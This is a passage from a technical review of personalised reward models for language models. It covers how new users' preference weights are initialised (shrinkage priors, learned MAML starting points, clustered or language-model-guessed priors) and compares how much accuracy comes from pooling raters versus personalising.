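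Even on a quadratic loss, the two methods respond differently to more data. Suppose the developer uses the average loss per observation, so that h doesn't depend on n, and chooses α so that αh is again 0.5. One step then moves Clara to 1.0, whether her estimate of 2 rests on four observations or 36. With 36 observations, the prior would have moved her to 1.8. If the developer adds up the losses instead, 36 observations make the curve nine times as steep as four do, so αh becomes 4.5 and one step overshoots to 9.

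In cognitive science, *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) argues that it is unclear how training for a fixed number of passes through the data could achieve the trade-off between fit and closeness that Grant and colleagues describe. It adds that, even if the equivalence held outside linear regression, nothing guarantees that the implied prior would be the one the researchers wanted. Someone who takes ten steps from the population mean is also choosing the prior's spread, probably without working out what it is.

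If the search runs to convergence, the starting point may not matter. A strictly convex loss has at most one minimum, and gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reaches it from anywhere. In the example, Clara ends up at 2 whether she starts at the population mean or at −50. A prior, by contrast, still affects the result after convergence, and its influence fades only as she supplies more data.

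Clara is unlikely to have a strictly convex loss, however, because she has made so few comparisons. For one comparison, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss is

−(1 − p)Δ

where p is the predicted probability of her choice and Δ is the list of score differences between the answer she chose and the one she rejected. If the two answers are equally formal, the entry for formality is zero and her formality weight doesn't move. If none of her comparisons differ in formality, she keeps the pooled value for it however long the search runs.

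The same applies to combinations of weights. Four comparisons can move eight weights in at most four independent directions, and plain gradient descent leaves the starting values unchanged in the rest. In the directions that do move, the search may never converge. If none of the four lists of differences is a combination of the others, some set of weights predicts all four choices correctly, and making those weights larger always improves the fit. Their size then depends on a penalty or on stopping the search early.

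A prior with correlations can change a weight that a person's own comparisons don't test. It raised Clara's length weight to 0.5 although she had only compared answers of equal length, whereas ordinary gradient descent would have left that weight where it started. Grant and colleagues note that a developer can bring such correlations into gradient descent by multiplying each gradient by a learned matrix.

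### What the published methods do with a new user

Shenfeld and colleagues fit a new user's weights in PReF by logistic regression, which here finds the weights that make her choices most probable under Bradley–Terry. They add a penalty of (β/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This is shrinkage with μ = 0 and τ² = 1/β, so it pulls Clara towards having no preferences rather than average ones. If she makes no comparisons, all her weights are zero, and the model can't predict even a choice on which every rater agreed.

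Their experiments used a regularisation weight of 0.02. If the same value applies to new users, it corresponds to a prior variance of 50, which is a weak pull. In the formality example, four formal choices out of four would give Clara a weight of about 3.9 and a 98% chance of choosing the formal answer next time, compared with 74% under a prior variance of 1. (The scores in PReF have different units, so only the contrast carries over.)

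PReF makes up for some of this by choosing its questions. After each choice, it calculates the matrix

H = Σ p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ + βI

The sum runs over the user's comparisons so far, and I is the identity matrix. H is large in directions where her choices have determined her weights well and small where they haven't. So the next question should be a pair of answers whose scores differ in the direction where H is smallest. Before she makes any choices, H is the same in every direction, and PReF asks a random question.

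Suppose β is 1 and Clara's first pair differs by one point in warmth and not at all in length. After her choice, H is 1.24 for warmth and still 1 for length, so the next pair should differ in length. PReF uses a language model to write two answers with the required difference in scores. In tests on simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The method also leaves fewer directions untested by Clara's comparisons, but she must be willing to answer questions she didn't ask for.

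Bose and colleagues use no penalty in LoRe to pull a new user's weights towards the raters' mean. They hold the basis reward functions fixed and choose the weights that best fit the new user's comparisons, with the usual requirement that weights are non-negative and add up to one. If Clara has made no comparisons, every permitted set of weights fits equally well, and she gets whatever values the search started from.

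After one comparison, LoRe's best fit is usually extreme. Clara preferred an answer that was ahead by 1.5 on length and by 1.0 on warmth. Length gives that answer its largest lead, so among weights that add up to one, the best fit is 1 for length and 0 for warmth, which treats her as caring only about length.

In practice, the search may stop before it gets there. Eldagla and colleagues explain that LoRe enforces the requirement with a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. A softmax can approach a weight of exactly 1 but never reach it, so the result depends on the starting values and the number of steps. Extreme weights also suited some of the simulated users in Bose and colleagues' tests of LoRe, because in the most diverse population each user's preferences closely matched one of ten existing reward models.

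Barreto and colleagues also hold the basis fixed in their reward-feature model and fit the new user's weights by logistic regression on that user's comparisons. They put no limits on the weights and describe no prior. A user who has made no comparisons again gets the starting weights, which the regression doesn't specify.

Those values could have mattered a great deal in the experiments, which used a learning rate of 0.00001 and about 384 updates per user. Each update moves the weights by at most the learning rate times the length of Δ, so all 384 together move them by at most about 0.004 times the greatest such length. Unless the basis reward functions produce very large scores, the search stops long before convergence. Stopping early does little harm to held-out accuracy if the search starts from zero, because tiny weights can still rank two answers correctly. But if it started from the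 raters' mean, most users' weights would stay close to that mean.

Eldagla and colleagues shrink new users towards the pooled value. In one of their experiments, they fitted Reward Basis Decomposition to 140 raters, then fixed the basis V and the shared weights w̄. For each of 60 new users, they learned only the personal deviation δ_u from 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons, with a penalty on its size. A user who has made no comparisons has a deviation of zero, so their weights are w̄.

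Their penalty differs from the prior in the shrinkage formula because, in training, they add it to the average loss per comparison. If they kept that form for new users, more comparisons would make the estimate less noisy but would not weaken the pull towards w̄. In the single-weight example, k would stay at 0.5 after 36 observations instead of rising to 0.9. They would have to divide the penalty by the number of comparisons the user has made for it to behave like a fixed prior.

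The methods also treat partial silence differently. Suppose Clara's only comparison is between two equally warm answers, and she chooses the longer one:

| Method | Weights after no comparisons | Warmth weight after her choice |
|---|---|---|
| PReF | All zero | Zero |
| LoRe | Starting values | Moves towards zero |
| Reward-feature model | Starting values | Starting value |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | Shared weights | Shared value, if the two basis functions don't overlap |
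| Hierarchical Bayes | Population mean | Population mean, adjusted for any correlation with length |

Her choice contained no evidence about warmth, but LoRe still lowers the warmth weight because the weights must add up to one, so more weight on length leaves less for warmth.

PReF could use the raters' average weights by replacing ‖w‖² with ‖w − w̄‖² in its penalty. A user who has answered no questions would then get those average weights, and the rest of the regression would stay the same. PReF could still choose questions with the same formula for H, but the values of H would change because p depends on the weights estimated so far.

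## Is there a better starting point than the average?

The average of the raters' weights is easy to calculate, but it may not be a good starting point. The starting weights have to be adjusted to fit a new user based on her first few choices, and averaging ignores how far those choices will move them. Researchers have tried training a starting point to adjust well after a few choices, keeping several starting points for different kinds of people, and asking a language model to guess where someone should start. Only some of them checked whether the result was better than the average.

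### Training the starting point

In Meta Reward Modeling (January 2026), Cai and colleagues train the starting weights with a version of MAML, a general method for finding starting values from which a model learns new tasks quickly. They treat each rater as a task, so that training simulates adapting to a new user.

The computer divides a rater's comparisons into a small support set, which stands in for a new user's first choices, and a larger query set. It copies the shared starting weights, w₀, and takes one gradient step on the support set:

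w_i = w₀ − α∇L_i(w₀, support)

L_i is the Bradley–Terry loss on rater i's comparisons, and α is the learning rate. Suppose w₀ is the average of Ana's and Ben's weights (−0.4 for length and 0.65 for warmth), and the support set contains only Clara's choice of the long, friendly answer. The starting weights give her choice a probability of 51%. One step with α = 0.5 changes the weights to −0.03 for length and 0.89 for warmth, which raises the probability to 70%.

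This inner step changes only the copy. In the outer step, the computer uses the adapted weights to predict the query set, adds up the losses over a batch of raters, and changes w₀ to reduce the total:

w₀ ← w₀ − β∇ Σ L_i(w_i, query)

The gradient is taken with respect to w₀ rather than w_i, so it measures how changing the starting point would change the predictions made after adaptation. The same calculation updates the basis reward functions, and the full version gives extra influence to raters whose query losses stay high. For a new user, the system takes one or a few inner steps from w₀ on her comparisons and stores the result.

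Cai and colleagues tested the method on 1,287 PRISM participants, half of them raters and half new users, and repeated the test with 20 random splits. They used only two basis reward functions, because adding more made no noticeable difference. The model predicted 64.8% of held-out choices for raters and 64.9% for new users. When the researchers trained each person's weights independently instead, accuracy fell to 63.1% for both groups. A version that kept the two-level training but replaced the weighted basis functions with a single small network scored 63.8%.

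The learned starting point, w₀, and the training that goes with it add about 1.7 points, more than the method's lead over an ordinary reward model that ignores who the user is. But the ablation doesn't compare w₀ with the average. For that, Cai and colleagues would have had to keep their basis reward functions, start every user at the mean of the raters' fitted weights and take the same inner step. The variant without meta-learning presumably also lost the basis functions trained for quick adaptation, so some of the 1.7 points may not come from w₀.

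It is also unclear how much the inner step contributes. The researchers used Adam, an optimiser whose first step changes each weight by about the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size, and they set that rate to 0.001 for PRISM. Moving two weights by 0.001 hardly changes any prediction unless the basis functions produce very large scores. Accuracy on new users rose as those users supplied more examples, so adaptation probably helps somewhat, but much of the benefit could come from a better shared model. Meta-learning can find shortcuts that work on the training tasks without learning to adapt. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) reports this failure in an attempt to learn prompts that would adapt to new users.

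Simulated users with sharply different tastes give larger gains. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, reran Meta Reward Modeling with a small language model on three such datasets:

| Dataset | One shared reward model | Meta Reward Modeling | P-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 (two groups of users) | 49.9% | 69.6% | 75.4% |
| UF-P-4 (four groups) | 58.4% | 59.4% | 64.0% |
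| PersonalLLM (individual mixtures of reward models) | 48.8% | 58.2% | 61.3% |

Wang and colleagues' own method, P-TTT, also trains a starting point for fast adaptation, but it adapts some of the language model's internal weights, which far outnumber two preference weights. They suggest that a short list of weights may be too restrictive for complicated preferences.

### Why the learned point need not be the average

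A single weight shows where this kind of training leads. Suppose person i's loss is (h_i/2)(w − ŵ_i)², where ŵ_i is the weight that fits them best and h_i is the curvature. One step from w₀ leaves a gap of (1 − αh_i)(w₀ − ŵ_i), so the loss after adaptation is

(h_i/2)(1 − αh_i)²(w₀ − ŵ_i)²

Adding this up over everyone and setting the derivative to zero gives the best starting point:

w₀ = Σ h_i(1 − αh_i)² ŵ_i / Σ h_i(1 − αh_i)²

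This is a weighted average in which each person's weight is proportional to h_i(1 − αh_i)². The population mean weights everyone equally, and the pooled fit, which minimises the loss with no adaptation, weights each person in proportion to h_i.

Suppose person A has a best weight of 4 and a curvature of 1, while person B has a best weight of 0 and a curvature of 0.2. If α is 0.5, A counts for 1 × 0.5² = 0.25 and B counts for 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.162. The learned starting point is then (4 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.162) / (0.25 + 0.162) = 2.43.

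| Starting point | Weight | Total loss before the step | Total loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population mean | 2.00 | 2.40 | 0.82 |
| Pooled fit | 3.33 | 1.33 | 0.96 |
| Learned starting point | 2.43 | 1.83 | 0.79 |

The pooled fit is the best of the three starting points for people who never compare any answers, but the worst after one step. This is because it is close to A, who covers half of any distance in one step, and far from B, who moves only a tenth of the way to 0. The learned point does best after the step, but only slightly better than the mean.

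*How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (2020) derives the same weighting for linear regression with many parameters. It calls a task hard if gradient descent approaches the solution slowly, as it does for B. Ordinary pooled training ends closer to the solutions of the easy tasks, while MAML gives the hard ones relatively more influence.

The learned point depends on the learning rate, α, and the number of training steps. In the example, it coincides with the mean at α = 0.61. At α = 1, A reaches 4 in one step from anywhere, so A has no effect on the learned point and everybody starts at B's weight of 0. *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning* (Charles and Konečný, 2021) proves a general result for quadratic losses, which implies that the exponent 2 becomes 2K after K steps. Two steps with α = 0.5 bring the learned point down to 1.29. A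 developer who adjusts the optimiser to speed up training may therefore also change whose tastes the starting point resembles.

B is "hard" without having unusual tastes. Under Bradley–Terry, the curvature at a given weight depends on how much the compared answers differ, not on which ones the person chose. At a weight of zero, the curvature is 1 if the answers are two points apart in formality and 0.2 if they are about 0.9 points apart. In effect, B saw pairs that gave less information about B's preference for formality. Cai and colleagues also add up the loss over a person's comparisons, so making more comparisons raises the curvature.

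*When Does Adaptation Win?* (2026) shows that, for quadratic losses and one step, if everyone has the same curvature, the learned starting point is the mean of their best weights at any learning rate. This doesn't always hold for real comparisons, because the Bradley–Terry loss isn't quadratic. Dora, Emil and Farah all compare the same kind of pair, so their curvatures are equal at any shared weight. But with enough comparisons from each and one step of size 1, their learned starting point is −0.38, which is close to the pooled fit of −0.36 and opposite in sign to the mean of their best weights, +0.33.

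### One centre or several?

Every starting point so far has been a single list of weights. Suppose half of all users have a formality weight of 3 and the other half have a weight of −3. The mean, the pooled fit and the learned point are all 0, which doesn't predict whether a user prefers formal or informal responses. No pooled value could do better for a user who hasn't chosen anything yet, because she is equally likely to belong to either group.

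The predictions start to differ after her first choice. If the prior has two narrow peaks, at 3 and −3, and she picks the more formal answer, the probability that she belongs to the formal camp rises to 95%. The model then gives a 91% chance that she will pick the formal answer again. A single bell curve with the same mean and variance gives 77%, because it puts much of its probability on moderate people who don't exist. A single narrow bell curve around 0 does much worse still, because it treats her choice as noise.

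In *CoPL*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested one shared reward model on 10,000 simulated users, half of whom preferred the more helpful answer and half the more honest one. The model correctly predicted 74.5% of choices on pairs where the two groups agreed, but only 49.9%, about chance, where they disagreed. This difference is not visible in its overall accuracy of 61.8%.

CoPL gives each rater an embedding, which it learns from a graph linking raters to the answers they chose or rejected. To place a new user, it finds raters who preferred at least one of the same answers and takes a weighted average of their embeddings. A rater's weight is proportional to

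exp(γ/κ)

where γ is the logarithm of the probability that the rater's embedding gives to all the new user's choices, and κ controls how sharply the weights favour the best match. With κ = 1 this is Bayes' rule, for a prior in which the new user is equally likely to be a copy of any of these raters.

Applied to preference weights, the method would estimate Clara's formality weight at 3.65 after she picks the more formal answer once, because Dora would count for 81% of the estimate and Emil and Farah for about 10% each. If she picked the less formal answer instead, the estimate would be −1.97. The method adapts very quickly, but its estimate always lies between existing raters' weights. If Clara's true weight is 2, Dora will look like an ever better match than the other two as Clara makes more choices, and the estimate will approach Dora's 5. With thousands of raters there is likely to be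 a closer match, though perhaps not for someone with rare tastes.

In a harder test with four groups, Choi and colleagues gave each of 100 new users 16 comparisons. CoPL predicted 61.6% of their other choices. An unweighted average of the same neighbours' embeddings scored 59.9%, and an embedding fitted to the new user's comparisons alone scored 59.2%. A shared model with no personalisation scored 55.7%. Choosing the neighbours seems to provide most of the gain over the shared model, and weighting them adds a little under two points. But the test was designed with clear-cut groups of users, which is ideal for a method that relies on finding similar people.

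In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba (February 2026) look for similar people among real users. P-GenRM is a language model that writes a description of the user's tastes and a scoring rubric before it scores any answers. They report grouping these descriptions into 50 clusters, each with a central "user prototype" that further training adjusts to help predict choices. For a new user, P-GenRM finds the nearest prototype and picks the most similar users attached to it. It scores each answer several times using the new user's history and once using each similar user's history, then averages each set of scores and adds the two averages.

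The prototypes are therefore not starting weights that a user's choices gradually overwrite. The two averages count equally however much history the user has, which in the shrinkage formula would mean fixing k at one half. Zhang and colleagues tested different combinations on personalised subsets of PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots:

| Scorings from the user's own history | Similar users | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
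|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 8 | 8 | 74.9% | 67.4% |
| 32 | 0 | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9% | 57.7% |

The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, which each use 16 scorings. Replacing half of the user's own scorings with those of similar users raises accuracy by 1.0 point on Chatbot Arena and 0.8 on PRISM, but the standard errors are about that large or larger. Accuracy is poor with only similar users' scorings, and using 16 similar users is worse than using none. Presumably the ninth to sixteenth most similar people are no longer similar enough to help.

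### A prior with room for strangers

The raters in CoPL's average are single points, with no allowance for people who fall between them or outside them. Puech and colleagues allow for both in CODuel, a system from October 2026 that learns which of six teaching styles a student likes. For each question it shows answers in two styles, and the student picks one. After n students have finished, the prior for the next student's weights is

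λ N(0, v₀I) + (1 − λ) Σ π_k N(μ_k, Σ_k), with λ at least 20/(20 + n)

N(μ, Σ) is a bell curve with centre μ and covariance Σ. The curves in the sum describe the kinds of student seen so far, and π_k is the share of students of kind k. The broad curve centred on zero is for students unlike any of these. It has at least half the probability after 20 students and at least 5% after 350. When the broad curve fits a finished session better than any other curve, CODuel adds a new one, up to a maximum of 16.

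During a session, each choice updates the student's estimated weights within every curve and the probability of each curve. CODuel also runs a learner that starts every student from the broad curve alone. It uses the population prior to choose the answers only while that prior has predicted past students' choices better than this learner has.

Puech and colleagues tested CODuel on students role-played by a language model, with 24 questions each. They scored how good the displayed answers were for the student, on a scale where random pairs of styles score 0 and always showing the two best would score 100. Even the best fixed weights for each student, chosen in hindsight, would score 81 to 85.

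| Method | Eight new student profiles | 350 students with mixed traits | 350 students with mixed traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Each student learned separately | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| HierTS, which learns the population mean | 23 | 37 | 38 |

HierTS, an earlier method, assumes that students' preferences vary around an unknown mean, which it learns from past sessions. It did about ten points better than learning about each student separately when students had mixed traits, but seven points worse when they had eight distinct profiles. Preferences shared by all students accounted for 7% of the variation in how they valued the answers in the eight-profile group, and 13% in each of the other groups. The mean is useful roughly to the extent that people share preferences.

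In its developers' tests, CODuel benefited more from a good estimate of how people differ from the average than from having several averages. On the simulated students used for development, a single bell curve did as well as the mixture, provided that CODuel learned the curve's covariance from past students. With one narrow curve instead, the avoidable shortfall in answer quality rose by 16%, and by 9% to 30% on the three groups in the table. HierTS learns the centre but not the covariance, which may be why it struggled, although it also uses a different rule for choosing which answers to show.

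Several centres may still be worthwhile when users fall into clear camps. In a separate numerical simulation, CODuel's lead over other methods was largest when users fell into a few types and smallest when they formed a single cluster. The check on past predictions also helped in that simulation. Without it, CODuel did 13% worse than learning about each user separately when users had nothing in common.

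### Guessing from facts about the person

All these methods need data from earlier users. Agentic-Priors (Arcanjo and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this by taking the mean of the prior from a language model's guesses. The model's input can be a description of the choice alone, or it can also include facts about the person, such as age, income and the purpose of a trip.

The researchers tested this on seven surveys and travel diaries, with 100 test users from each. Their strongest benchmark was a population prior, fitted by hierarchical Bayes to everyone else who took part, usually several hundred people or more. The table gives the accuracy of each prior before the user has made any choices:

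| Choice | Uninformed prior | Language model, task only | Language model, with facts | Population prior | Population prior, with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, maglev or car (Switzerland) | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 68.5% | 70.3% |
| Everyday trips (London) | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 71.1% | 78.3% |
| Cars (United States) | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| Cars (China) | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
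| Electric or petrol car | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 65.8% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 46.1% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.1% | 74.5% |

Given facts about the person, the language model's prior beats the uninformed prior on all seven datasets, by 5 to 40 points. The two largest gains, on the Swiss and London data, slightly overstate the improvement because the uninformed prior did worse there than picking at random. The population prior, given the same facts, does better than the language model's prior on every dataset.

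Facts about the person improved the language model's accuracy on the two transport datasets and on beer, but lowered it on the other four. On those four, they also added almost nothing to the population prior. Age and income may reveal little about which car or credit card someone wants. The language model mostly contributes general knowledge of the task, such as that people dislike paying more and travelling longer, so its guess is more like a population average than a description of the user.

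Arcanjo and colleagues worked out how many people a developer would have to survey to match the language model's prior with facts. The number ranged from about 6 to about 40 when judged by log-loss, which also penalises misplaced confidence. It was at most about 6 when judged by accuracy, except for beer, where it was about 65. The prior's advantage over an uninformed one faded quickly. For London trips, electric cars and beer, a single choice by the user closed the gap in accuracy.

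To find out what the language model gets wrong, the researchers combined its mean with the population prior's covariance. Before a person had made any choices, this changed accuracy by no more than two points, so nearly all of the shortfall came from the mean. The covariance mattered much more after some choices. The combination made accuracy improve faster on every dataset except the Swiss one, and by the last choice it was within about a point of the population prior on four of the seven. As with CODuel, a better covariance made up for much of the error in the mean.

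A developer could not use Agentic-Priors directly with the reward models in PReF, LoRe or Meta Reward Modeling, because a language model can't estimate how much someone values an unnamed basis reward function. The developer would first have to replace the learned functions with qualities people can describe, such as length and warmth.

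## How much is gained by pooling, and how much by personalising?

On comparisons made by real people, pooling accounts for most of the measured improvement, and personal weights add between zero and about two points of held-out accuracy. Some of the best-known papers report much larger gains, but those come from simulated people, from comparison with a baseline that wasn't a pooled model, or from data with a formatting error.

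To separate the two effects, researchers need to score three models on the same held-out comparisons: a base reward model trained elsewhere, a pooled model with a single set of weights fitted to all the raters, and the full model with personal weights. The pooled model's improvement over the base model is the gain from pooling, and any further improvement from the full model is the gain from personalising. If researchers leave out the pooled model, they attribute both gains to personalising.

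### Real raters and simulated ones

Most of the evidence comes from four datasets, and real people made the choices in three of them.

| Dataset | Who chooses | What they compare | Comparisons per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people from 75 countries | Replies from 21 language models in the person's own conversations | About 8 upwards, depending on how researchers form pairs |
| Community Alignment | 15,000 people in five countries | Alternative answers to a prompt | A median of 225 among 200 of the more active raters |
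| Reddit TLDR | Human annotators | Two summaries of a Reddit post | About 4,000 for each of 40 annotators |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated users | Answers from eight language models | As many as the researchers want |

PRISM participants scored several replies at once, so researchers have to convert the scores into pairs, and they do this in different ways. No two participants judged the same replies, so the data don't show how often they disagreed about a given pair. For the same reason, PReF could not be trained on the original data, because it needs several people's choices on each pair. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had a language model play the participants and supply 50 choices for each prompt. Their results on PRISM measure how well PReF predicts these simulated choices, rather than choices made by the participants themselves.

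PersonalLLM has 10,402 prompts, each with eight answers, and every answer has been scored by ten reward models. A simulated user is a set of ten non-negative weights that add up to one, with one weight for each reward model. Researchers can make these users nearly alike or very different. For each prompt, the user's preferred answer is the one with the highest weighted score, and it is compared with the one with the lowest. Most of these comparisons are easy, because the best and worst of eight answers usually differ in ways that everyone cares about. The simulation also suits factorised models, especially LoRe, because the simulated users have exactly the kind of weights that LoRe allows.

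### The favourable results

Barreto and colleagues used simulated raters to test reward-feature models on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 pairs of answers. They wrote 13 functions that measure properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Each rater likes or dislikes each property and picks the answer with the higher total score. The model did not have access to these functions and had to learn its own from the raters' choices.

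With ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, a model with 32 basis reward functions predicted about 70% of their other choices. It adapted well with 30 comparisons, and further comparisons helped only slightly. When the adapted model was used to choose among up to 40 answers to a prompt, its choices beat the pooled model's more often as the number of answers grew. Two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better than chance at inferring a user's taste from ten of that user's choices included in the prompt, though much stronger models have since replaced them.

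Simulated raters of this kind can make pooling useless. If each property is as likely to be liked as disliked, every possible rater has an equally likely opposite who makes the reverse choice on every pair. Half of the population then prefers each answer, so no pooled model can predict more than 50% of choices correctly. When Barreto and colleagues made the raters' tastes more alike, the pooled model improved while the larger reward-feature models stayed roughly level, so personalising helped less.

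The researchers then used existing reward models as the users, to come closer to real people. Each model had learned from human choices, so it reflected the average taste of some group. Because the models tended to agree, the researchers first removed every pair on which at most two disagreed with the majority. They then trained on all but one of the models and adapted to the last with 50 comparisons. On the remaining pairs, the reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. The researchers conjectured that its advantage would be greater with individual people, whose differences would not have been averaged away. Experiments on real raters have not supported this so far.

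PReF has the best-known result with real people. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF used the first 15 comparisons to estimate how much weight each volunteer gave to its basis reward functions. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it rewritten to suit those weights. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Although the basis reward functions came from 84 simulated users with preferences such as "concise" or "verbose", they seem to have captured something real people care about.

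The experiment shows that people preferred PReF's answers to GPT-4o's default ones, but not that personalisation was the reason. If most of the volunteers happened to like shorter answers than GPT-4o usually gives, answers written using the volunteers' average weights would also have beaten the default, perhaps by as much. To find out, the researchers would have needed a third version of each answer, written for the average volunteer.

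In PReF's simulated experiments, its answers won about 10% more often than a pooled reward model's on PRISM with role-played participants, and over 25% more often on the dataset that supplied its basis functions.

LoRe's published results do compare a personalised model with a pooled one, partly on real raters. Bose and colleagues give these accuracies, averaged over raters and new users:

| Dataset | Base reward model | Pooled model | LoRe |
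|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 58.0% | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| Reddit TLDR (150 comparisons per rater) | 56.8% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 77.3% | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| PersonalLLM, most similar users | 83.2% | 93.2% | 96.0% |

On PRISM, LoRe scored 71.0% for new users with fewer than four comparisons per person, while the pooled model scored 61.0%.

### The brackets around the rejected answers

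Eldagla and colleagues found a serious error when they ran LoRe's released code. The code stored each chosen answer as ordinary text but each rejected answer as a Python list, so the rejected answers reached the reward model with square brackets, quotation marks and commas around them. A model could predict every choice by picking the answer without brackets, even in the held-out comparisons, which had the same flaw.

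With this preprocessing, held-out accuracy was about 98%. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers identically, it fell to about 59%, no better than the base reward model. They discarded 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns because these had an empty pair of brackets instead of a rejected answer. They also fixed a separate bug that had replaced the base model's scoring direction with an unrelated column of numbers from inside the network.

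LoRe's developers have said privately that the preprocessing bug affected the published accuracies. The 71.0% on PRISM is therefore unreliable, but the bug alone doesn't explain that figure or LoRe's lead over the pooled model. The brackets marked the rejected answers in the same way for every rater, so they should have helped both models equally, and both should have scored close to 98%. Two other groups have since run LoRe on PRISM and got 63.0% and 60.0%, in both cases slightly less than their own pooled models.

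### Removing the personal part

Reward Basis Decomposition keeps the shared and personal parts of the weights separate, so a researcher can set all the personal deviations to zero after training and measure how much accuracy drops.

Eldagla and colleagues did this with 200 raters from Community Alignment. The base reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices, and Reward Basis Decomposition beat it by 3.0 points. The whole improvement came from the shared part, as the personal deviations contributed −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 between training runs.

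LoRe, which has no shared part to fall back on, scored 3.2 points below the base model on the same corrected data. It predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of new ones, so it had mostly memorised the raters' answers. With a single basis reward function, which leaves little room for memorising, it almost tied with the base model.

Removing the penalty on the deviations left their contribution at −0.12 points, with a standard deviation of 0.24, and eight penalties from 1 to 16 made no difference either. This suggests that the null result was not caused by a heavy penalty shrinking the deviations to zero. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, a direction fitted to another randomly chosen rater predicted a person's choices about as well as one fitted to that person.

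Personal deviations didn't help the 60 new users in the researchers' adaptation experiment either:

| Comparisons from each new user | Shared weights only | With personal deviation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.24 ± 1.29 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.14 ± 0.97 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.34 ± 0.36 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.53 ± 0.34 |

The base reward model scored 63.8% for these users, so the shared weights raised the score by 2.9 points for people who had played no part in choosing them. Adapting to a person's first five comparisons lowered the score by 1.24 points, but this is less than one standard deviation over the three runs. The table gives only weak evidence that adaptation does harm, but stronger evidence that it doesn't help, since the difference was negative at every size.

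Pooling also helped on PRISM, where the shared direction raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3%. But the improvement didn't carry over to Community Alignment, where the direction fitted to PRISM scored 59.8%, below the base model's 63.6%. A direction fitted to Community Alignment scored 70.5% on the same split. Pooled weights learned from one set of people, prompts and answers can therefore do worse on another set than no pooled weights at all. The pooled weights didn't simply encode a preference for longer answers, since the number of words in an answer predicted only 50.8% of choices on Community Alignment.

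### Could the method have found personal preferences?

Personal preferences would appear to add nothing if the method couldn't detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues planted preferences in the data and tried to recover them.

One test used 60 invented users, with different combinations of likes and dislikes over ten qualities, and 1,200 answers written by a language model. All the users judged the same pool of answers, so a shared direction could not succeed just by recognising text tailored to each user. In 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two users disagreed about which answer was better.

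| Weights used to predict a simulated user's choices | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base reward model | 48.0% |
| One direction for everybody | 52.2% |
| Another user's direction | 57.7% |
| The user's own fitted direction | 91.1% |
| The planted direction | 100% |

So the method finds personal preferences when they are strong and consistent. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 points better than somebody else's, while the advantage on real raters was about zero. But even with planted preferences, in a version that varied how much the users differed, about half of the fitted directions were closer to another user's planted direction than to the right one.

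The other test used real PRISM answers, with 15 comparisons per person. The researchers picked a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space that represents answers, removed any existing preference along it and added an artificial one. Half of the users favoured the direction and half favoured its opposite. The model correctly predicted 53.9% of held-out choices without the artificial preference and 82.7% with it, so 15 comparisons are enough to reveal a preference of that strength.

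But even the weakest artificial preference was strong. It was half as long as the typical difference between two answers, and all of it lay along one direction. If a difference of typical length were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, only about 1/64 of its length would lie along each one, so the artificial preference was roughly 32 times as large. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't rule out weaker preferences, or ones that the model represents differently.

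### Pooled models against personalised ones

Cai and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with six kinds of personalised model alongside a pooled one. Two of the six were LoRe and their own Meta Reward Modeling. Of the others, GPO and VPL feed a person's earlier choices into a shared network, PAL describes each person as a mixture of prototypes, and SynthesizeMe writes a persona for a language model to judge by. The results in the Reddit TLDR column are based on 150 comparisons per rater.

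| Method | Source of the embeddings | PRISM | Reddit TLDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward model | Skywork V1 | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Base reward model | Skywork V2 | 60.3% | 64.4% |
| Pooled model | Skywork V1 | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| GPO | Skywork V1 | 64.2% | 68.6% |
| VPL | Skywork V1 | 64.3% | 67.8% |
| PAL | Skywork V1 | 61.5% | 66.5% |
| LoRe | Skywork V1 | 63.0% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe, prompting only | Its own language model | 63.7% | 66.5% |
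| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | Its own language model | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Skywork V1 | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Skywork V2 | 65.3% | 69.7% |

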